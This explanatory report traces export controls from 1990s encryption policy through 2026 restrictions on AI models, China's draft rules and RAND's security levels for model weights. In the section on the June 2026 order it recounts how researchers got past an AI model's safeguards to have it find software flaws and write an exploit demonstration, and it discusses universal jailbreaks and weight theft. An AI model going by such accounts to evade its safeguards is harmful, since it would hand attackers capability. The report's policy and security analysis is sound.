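A personal computer of 1992 could try all the 40-bit keys in about a month. DES used 56-bit keys, and American officials said in 1997 and 1998 that breaking it took thousands of computers working for months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the project cost about $210,000 and took fewer than ten people, all part-time. In July 1998 the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter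 of the possible keys at 88.8 billion a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9.4 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

A year earlier, at a hearing in Congress, the director of the FBI had asked the NSA's deputy director how long a $3 million supercomputer would need to read one message, and was told 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. The same money would have paid for about 14 of EFF's machines, which together could have tried every 64-bit key in under six months. In January 1999 a worldwide team cut the time to find a 56-bit key to under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

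### Foreign availability

Section 4(c) of the Export Administration Act, in the U.S. Code's *General provisions* (2000), barred the President from controlling exports of goods that foreign suppliers offered without restriction, if the quantity and quality of the foreign goods made the control ineffective. He could keep the control if he had evidence that dropping it would harm national security or foreign policy.

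The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* divide the test for foreign availability into four parts. The country must actually be able to get the product, the source must lie outside American jurisdiction, there must be enough of the product to defeat the control's purpose, and its quality must be comparable. The test is a legal way of judging whether the buyer would have had the product anyway.

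Encryption never had to pass this test. The munitions law did not require officials to consider whether a ban would work. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, where the test would have applied, but he exempted it at the same time. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) stated that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that the government could not debate the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products but did not have to. The regulations still contained the exemption in June 2026, although Congress has since recognised in the U.S. Code that controls imposed by one country alone on widely available items are generally less effective.

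### Counting the foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, started counting foreign encryption products in 1993 and had found 656 by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the list at George Washington University. They posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists and checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new entries by searching the web. After three weeks they had 805 products from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104.

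A product counted as strong if it offered at least one of five methods that allow longer keys than DES, such as Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys. At least 167 products, or 21 per cent, met this test. The true number may have been higher, since the three-week search must have missed some products. But some of the products counted may have been weak, because a few of the methods also work with short keys and a good method can fail in a badly written program.

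The count is convincing evidence that the knowledge had spread, as is the competition to replace DES as the government's standard, in which 10 of the 15 proposals came from outside the United States. The count is much weaker evidence of what people used. Each product is counted once, so a free program by a single author counts as much as the firewall from the Israeli company Check Point, which led the market with a 23 per cent share. The database did not record sales or users. It also did not record whether the maker could export freely, though a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that all the main producing countries controlled exports to some extent.

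Hoffman and colleagues say little about quality, except that foreign and American products were comparable on average. They base this on products that the authors' colleagues had bought or downloaded over the years, and they give no test results. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software, and some of the funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls. These interests matter more for the judgement of quality than for the count of products, because anyone could check that a listed product existed.

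Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, recalls that US officials first denied that foreign encryption products existed and then, after surveys had found hundreds, called them inferior. He thought the claim of inferiority was nonsense because cryptography was an international science. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, also disputed that American products were better. However, the 1996 government study also found that American software still dominated world markets. Foreign users could get strong encryption from hundreds of suppliers, but most used American programs that came with weak encryption or none.

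### Keeping encryption out of ordinary products

The best argument for the controls starts from this difference between what people could get and what they used. An agency that intercepts communications in bulk has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. If most messages are unencrypted, it can search them all, and the few encrypted ones stand out. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would make this kind of search impractical if enough people used it. EFF's machine would have needed six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, so it could have opened only about 14,000 messages a day. The agencies therefore had reason to care about the default settings in popular software, even if a determined user could find strong encryption elsewhere.

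Export controls also weakened the encryption sold inside the United States, where the government had no power to restrict it directly. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have built a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but two versions cost more and had to work with each other, and foreign customers would have seen that theirs was the weaker one. Adding encryption to a finished system is also difficult. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone.

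Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet conclude that the policy succeeded in preventing widespread use of encryption for forty of its fifty years. They also report that a 1996 National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, found that export policy was holding back strong encryption within the United States and considered this a fault. The panel wanted the government to relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. The critics and the government thus largely agreed that the controls slowed the use of encryption, but disagreed about whether that was good.

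Nobody measured how quickly encryption would have spread without the controls. For much of the forty years hardly any civilians wanted it, so the controls had little to prevent. According to Diffie and Landau, encryption also faced other obstacles. It was hard to build into communication systems, and it brought each buyer little benefit until nearly everyone had it. The 2005 version of their paper, five years after the rules changed, still describes the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule, but that description may date from their first draft in 2000.

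The controls did far less to stop people who went looking for encryption. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. EFF also published the design of its machine only on paper, because putting it online might have been a crime.

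In the formula for the value of a delay, $d_i$ was close to zero for a criminal who installed PGP, but could be years for someone who used the encryption that came with their browser. Officials publicly justified the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, who had the strongest motive to install stronger encryption. The controls were better suited to intercepting the ordinary communications of foreign companies and governments. The amount of useful intelligence this produced is secret, so outsiders can't calculate the benefit.

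### Lost sales and weaker protection

The evidence for lost sales consists mostly of individual cases. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. In four years it grew to 250 employees and won half the European market, according to a 1998 report by an advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so its American competitors were losing sales of other banking software too. Foreign companies also advertised that their products were free of American restrictions. These cases don't show how large the losses were in total, and Brokat might have done well even without the export controls.

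The export controls made ordinary users less secure. Short keys that let the NSA read a message also let criminals and foreign governments read it, and the cost of doing so fell every year. By 1998 a bank customer with an export browser was relying on a key that a $210,000 machine could find in seconds. EFF cites a count of 466 American and 281 foreign products that used DES at the end of 1997.

Some of the damage outlasted the controls. A browser and a website begin a secure connection by agreeing on a method of encryption. In the 1990s designers added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to the list of choices, and many websites still accepted them in 2015. In March of that year researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on the export-grade form of RSA, a common method of setting up a key. Logjam followed in May, and Bassill, a security blogger, described it as FREAK's counterpart for the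 Diffie-Hellman method.

In Diffie-Hellman, both sides know a large prime number $p$ and a base $g$. One side picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. The other picks $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Both can then calculate $g^{ab} \bmod p$ and use it as their key, while an eavesdropper would first have to work out $a$ or $b$. That is impractical if $p$ is large enough, but the export-grade primes had only 512 bits. Public-key methods need far longer numbers than DES does for the same protection. Diffie and Landau treat about 650 bits as equal to an ordinary 64-bit key.

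In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, David Adrian and colleagues report that after a week of preparatory calculations for a 512-bit prime, they needed only about a minute to break any connection that used it. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, they could attack connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular secure websites. An attacker had to get between the user and the website and alter their opening messages so that the two sides settled on the export-grade method. The attack could work even if the user had a modern browser and lived in the United States. Browser makers responded by refusing such short primes, 15 years after the government had stopped insisting on short keys.

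The controls caused this harm by leading companies to build weaker versions of their products, which then became part of shared standards. A developer that only withholds a product doesn't create such a weakness.

### Why the rules changed in 2000

In 1997 and 1998, the government let companies export 56-bit products in exchange for a promise to develop "key recovery" systems, which would let the authorities obtain the key. In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, it allowed 56-bit exports more freely, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys because the extra length cost them almost nothing.

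Internet commerce had given millions of people a reason to want encryption, and open-source software had made it harder to keep from them. A company could export an operating system from the United States without encryption, and programmers elsewhere could add it because they had the source code. No single manufacturer controlled the finished software. The US military also wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it.

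International cooperation was also failing. In 1998 the United States had persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption products from the controls only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. Then details of Echelon, an American-led interception network, emerged, and many Europeans suspected that it was spying on their companies. European governments now wanted strong encryption for their own protection.

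In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees responsible for it. Vice President Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced in September that the administration would make similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to set the rules. The new regulations of 14 January 2000 largely freed retail products of any key length from the controls after a single review. When the European Union removed most of its internal controls that June, the United States followed within weeks.

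Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". Equipment for large communications networks also stayed under tighter control than retail software.

### Controlling use when the knowledge is public

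The mathematics had been public for more than twenty years when the government relaxed the controls, so publication alone did not make them ineffective. They worked while a few American companies chose the settings for most of the world's users and few of those users cared enough to switch. They stopped working once customers chose products for their encryption and could get it elsewhere fairly easily. Identifying when that happened would have required knowing how many users were switching and how hard it was for them, which a count of foreign products, such as the 805, could not show.

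Such a control is therefore a poor defence against anyone willing to make an effort. Export controls on AI models share this weakness, because an attacker who wants a capable model will look for one, as users looked for Zimmermann's PGP, rather than settle for what a popular service offers.

The rules of 2000 suggest that control remains practical for large, specialised systems even after the knowledge and the ordinary product have spread. A government that buys encryption for a national telephone network needs such a system and a supplier to install and maintain it. The exporter knows who the customer is, and if it refuses the sale, the customer cannot download a replacement.

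## Government export controls on AI models in 2026

A foreign customer of a closed AI model depends on the supplier unless a comparable model is free to download. In June 2026 the US government used this dependence to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. In October China's government proposed requiring licences to export the most capable Chinese models, although anyone could already download some of them.

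### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours.

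The government was reacting to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides of the dispute in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

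The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never used these powers against all foreigners.

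It is doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its answers and access to it. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff. Some answers might count if they contain information necessary to make or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter covered all access, whatever the user asked. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it.

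The government could reply that letting a rival question a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

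On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

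### What the order kept from attackers

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and reuse it. CAISI later rated it as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including Opus 4.6 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also find the same flaws. Anthropic does not list GLM-5.2 among the models it tested, but a model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 could probably have written the demonstration too.

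Attackers did not have to wait for GLM-5.2, because the order left Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on sale. These tests come from a company that wanted to sell its product again, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

The tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and the underlying model can do much more. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and GLM-5.2 was far behind even the older Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, would have given Fable's users a capability that no downloadable model had. Nobody had found one by the time the order ended. Whether the order was reasonable depends on how likely such a jailbreak seemed on 12 June, and the government has not published its evidence.

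In the formula for the value of a delay, $d_i$ was at most 19 days, or about 0.6 months, and it was zero for anyone who could do the same with GPT-5.5. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from $B$, the defences built in the meantime. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If Sacks is right that the company had refused to act earlier, the order deserves some credit for this. But the classifier blocks something users can still get from several other models, and it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

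The loss to defenders was clearer. American partners could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some American and foreign partners were still waiting for access when the controls ended. Anthropic's other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview, so these partners lost only Mythos 5's improvement over Mythos Preview.

Foreigners could have got around the ban even if Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

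### Why published weights are exempt

American export rules do not cover technology that its owner has published, which means made available to the public without limits on passing it on. The government kept this exemption when it wrote a rule specifically for model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025. The rule requires a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any country if training took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists what it leaves out:

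- published weights
- closed models adapted from a published one, if the extra training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever is higher
- closed models that took fewer operations to train than the most powerful published model.

The last exclusion resembles the foreign availability test. If someone publishes a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, every closed model trained with fewer is exempt from the rule. But the number of operations is a poor guide to what a foreign user could get instead, since newer models such as Kimi K2.5 need far fewer operations to reach similar capability. A closed model could therefore stay controlled long after an equally capable one was free to download.

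The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, and many people, including some lawyers, now describe it as rescinded. The National Law Review points out that the department never removed the text from the regulations and could start enforcing it again without notice.

If it did, an American company would need a licence to send the weights of a very large model to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone. The exemption exists partly to protect free access to information. It is also practical, because any attempt to keep public information from particular people would probably be porous, according to Just Security.

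Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Restricting the published file no longer works, because users can copy it from each other. Exporters can still withhold weights that haven't been published. Cloud companies can also refuse to rent computers to customers who need them to run very large models, but this doesn't stop attackers from running smaller models on their own machines.

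### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies whose export the country bans or restricts. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. These include large models, chip designs, computing clusters and AI agents for sensitive settings such as national defence.

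The rules for large models cover their weights as well as unpublished material such as source code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need an export licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least $10^{26}$ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion weights, also called parameters.
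- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

No Chinese model released by 20 October appears to have met the first condition. Epoch AI estimates that the most compute used to train any of them was about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four of the models had more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion.

A model can be over one threshold and far below the other because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. A common rule of thumb for the number of training operations is

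$$C \approx 6 N_a D$$

where $N_a$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, from Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, 95 billion are active. By this rule it would reach $10^{26}$ operations only after about 175 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, 7 trillion tokens would be enough. The parameter threshold is therefore the one that matters for Chinese developers now, though they could avoid it by building models just under two trillion.

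The top-ten condition is much vaguer. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a single specialised skill, its safety or how much people use it, and the ministries have not named a body to do the ranking. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A ranking by use could therefore include some fairly ordinary models.

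China's draft rules would control new weights but exempt those that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. The draft also exempts the use of models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, whereas the American government restricted an online service in June.

| | US rule of January 2025 | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
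|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models above $10^{26}$ operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet one of three conditions |
| Online use | Not covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Weights already public | Exempt | None existed | Exempt |
| Status | In the regulations but not enforced | Lifted on 30 June | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

Exporters have had to register transfers of any of the 40 technologies since 16 October, including transfers already under way. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but this did not in itself make licences compulsory. The registration requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect, and the ministries can still change the thresholds before then.

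A commerce ministry spokesperson promised that open-source AI would be cleared immediately on filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If the ministry keeps its promise, the rules will hardly delay publication, which would fit President Xi's call in July to "encourage open-source", reported in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But in the same month, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the flow of models but is not yet doing so.

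### When the main supplier holds back

If China refused licences, it could delay attackers much longer than the American order did. When the United States restricts a closed model, a Chinese developer may publish something similar within months, and American law cannot prevent that. Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models. If they stopped, anyone unable to train a model would have to wait for the next-best publisher.

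Raschka's December figures give a rough idea of how long that might take. If Amazon's Ergo was the best open-weight model from outside China, losing the Chinese models would have set such users back about 84 days, the difference between Ergo's lag and Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

The delay could be longer, because many developers elsewhere start from Chinese models. About 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, build on Alibaba's Qwen, and their developers would also fall behind. The delay could be shorter if other companies saw an opportunity to replace the Chinese models. Nvidia, which profits when people buy chips to run open models, already leads a coalition that develops such models.

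China would gain none of this delay unless it also stopped developers from publishing weights at home, because a file that anyone in China could download would soon be available abroad.

The Chinese government may also restrict the wrong models if the goal is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk classes the controls on leading models mainly as protection for intellectual property. A government with that aim might refuse a licence for a harmless model with a valuable new design and grant one for a model that is good at hacking but uses well-known methods.

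### Access through subsidiaries

Export controls based on nationality are complicated to apply to companies with subsidiaries in several countries. The June order used a definition of "foreign" that includes companies not incorporated in the United States. By that definition, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company is not foreign, though some of its employees may be. A subsidiary with access could pass a model's answers to its parent, and the order also did not stop Americans from forwarding answers.

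The 2025 rule on weights is stricter about ownership. It gives more favourable treatment to applications from certain allied countries, but not if the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in an allied country would therefore not qualify. But Commerce does not enforce the rule, and the rule does not cover online use, so restricting such subsidiaries is largely left to the companies. Their regional bans do not all treat Chinese-owned subsidiaries the same way.

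Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the June order shut out Canadians while loopholes let China get the chips used to make such models. One loophole the episode lists involved overseas subsidiaries.

China has had the opposite problem of companies moving abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese regulators reversed the deal through a security review. Under the new rules, even a company that has already moved its headquarters has to register before a foreign owner takes control of listed Chinese technology, and it would later need a licence.

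The rules are less clear about transfers within a company. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to publishing weights or sharing code within a corporate group. If a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary trained a model in Singapore and published it, the ministry would probably have to show that the underlying technology had come from China.

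### Lost trust and lost customers

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American companies as well as the economies that build on American AI. Competitors soon used the order in their advertising. Z.AI promised access without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

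Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. In Z.AI's case, only the marketing could have been a response, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But much of that growth came before June, and the models' low prices may explain some of it. A better test would compare how much foreign and American companies spent on American models before and after the order. Both groups face the same prices, but the foreign companies have more reason to fear another ban.

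The same authors warn that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American laboratories from their own models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. This exaggerates the effect, because the ban did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born. It did apply to some of Anthropic's staff until the exception of 26 June, and Rozenshtein notes that such a restriction could exclude the researchers needed to fix a model's safeguards.

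Some of the damage came from how the government acted, and a clearer procedure might have avoided it. The Atlantic Council's article recommends public criteria for restricting a model and a written finding of harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. This limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted only 19 days. Public criteria would have been more useful, because foreign companies could have judged which models they might suddenly lose.

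### Free speech and licences for weights

A law requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Hardly anyone can read a file of weights for its meaning, and most people download it to run the model, so it resembles a machine more than a book. But researchers also study weights to learn how a model works, and publishing them is one way scientists share their results.

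Vagle argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections whatever the courts decide. This seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike the system down after agencies and companies have come to rely on it. Such protections normally include clear criteria, quick licensing decisions and the chance to appeal to a court. However, a deadline could be hard to meet because testers may need weeks to find out what a new model can do.

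The customer who sued over the June order also raised a free-speech argument, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". The term comes from an economic sanctions law that bars the President from blocking such materials. Commerce relied on a different law without that limit, so the argument looks weaker here. The export rules exempt published technology, which protects much the same interest. But that exemption is part of Commerce's own regulations, and the department could try to narrow it so that it no longer covers open-weight models. Developers would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

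## Protecting the leading laboratories' weights and training methods

Export rules apply to what a company chooses to supply. They don't help if someone copies a closed model's weights without permission, or if an engineer who knows how the company trained the model goes to work for a rival.

Stolen weights are useful immediately. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, whoever has them needs only the architecture (the design that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model without restrictions. That computing power costs far less than training. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate of under half a cent for a model to write about 750 words.

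A stolen training method gives the thief no model to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of RLHF before its publication could have improved every model it built afterwards, but only if it had the chips, data and engineers to build models. Most training methods would therefore be of little use to a criminal group, except to sell. Methods for improving a finished model are more dangerous in a criminal group's hands, because they are often cheap and a small team could apply them to an open-weight model.

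### Why methods spread faster than weights

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a thief needs all of them. If a 2-terabyte file sits on a machine that can send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying it takes 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice. The idea behind a new method, however, may fit into a few sentences. At a 2025 RAND workshop, experts said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through a conversation at a party.

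A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, since most of its staff never need to read the file. But researchers need to know the training methods to do their work, so these end up in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The methods then leave the company when researchers publish papers or change jobs. Rivals can also guess some of them from the product, as they did after OpenAI's o1 showed that long reasoning worked.

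Large training systems, with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to take than a single trick. Some of the skill needed to train models is also tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. An engineer who changes employers brings along this skill, which a stolen document would leave out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Researchers published many of these methods openly, including the transformer, so even perfect security against theft would have slowed their spread very little.

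### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, as it had with OPT-175B the year before. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on an online forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept copying them, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops.

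In July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Because of the leak, people whose applications Meta would have rejected got a model of this kind at most four and a half months earlier.

RAND mentions one other possible case of a leading model leaking. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so neither shows how hard it is to break into a laboratory that does not share its weights. No such break-in is publicly known, but that is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

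### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking without a particular target | Weights only on servers, with a log of all sensitive access |
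| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for all weights not in public use |

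SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. The leading states can each carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful get top priority. A laboratory at SL4 could therefore be safe for years and then become vulnerable once a government decides that the laboratory's newest model is worth an exceptional effort.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5.

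The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about the limit on how fast data can leave, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to normal work. A claim to have reached SL4 would therefore be less informative than a claim to SL2.

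### What is known about the laboratories' own security

Laboratories do not publicly state which level they have reached, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which SL2 already rules out.

Anthropic has its own scale. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3" protections, which include security controls and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 and narrowed the security standard the same month. According to the policy's version history, the standard originally covered threats from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by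 a state. The standard therefore seems weaker on insiders than RAND's SL3.

Anthropic recommends stronger security across the industry. It thinks developers will probably need something close to SL4 once a model can replace the few specialists able to design new chemical or biological weapons, or once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. But it does not commit to this level of security on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that makes them alone might fall behind.

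This reasoning partly applies to weight security, since a thief who finds one laboratory well guarded can try another with a similar model. It applies much less to a company that is clearly ahead, because nobody else has a model as good to steal.

Outsiders can check very little about how laboratories protect their weights and training methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves out details that could help attackers, although every full-time employee can see the complete version. The company's August 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security, according to a rud.is blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in that report that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The gap was in safeguards against misuse, not weight security, but it shows that a company can be wrong about its defences even when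 it describes them honestly.

Outside reviewers have examined other parts of Anthropic's reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Reviewers could examine the company's security claims just as critically and publish their conclusions without the details an attacker would want.

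### What a stolen model is worth to a rival

Suppose that a rival trails a laboratory by $L$ months and steals its newest model on the day the laboratory finishes it. The rival would have built an equally good model $L$ months later, so it gains $L$ months at first. After $t$ months, its own research has made up $t$ of them, and the stolen model is only $L - t$ months ahead of what the rival could have built. If we count a one-month advantage held for one month as 1, the total value of the theft is

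$$\int_0^L (L - t)\,dt = \frac{L^2}{2}$$

The value of the theft is 8 for a lag of four months and 32 for a lag of eight. Doubling the lag makes the theft four times as valuable because the rival starts with a larger advantage and also keeps it for longer.

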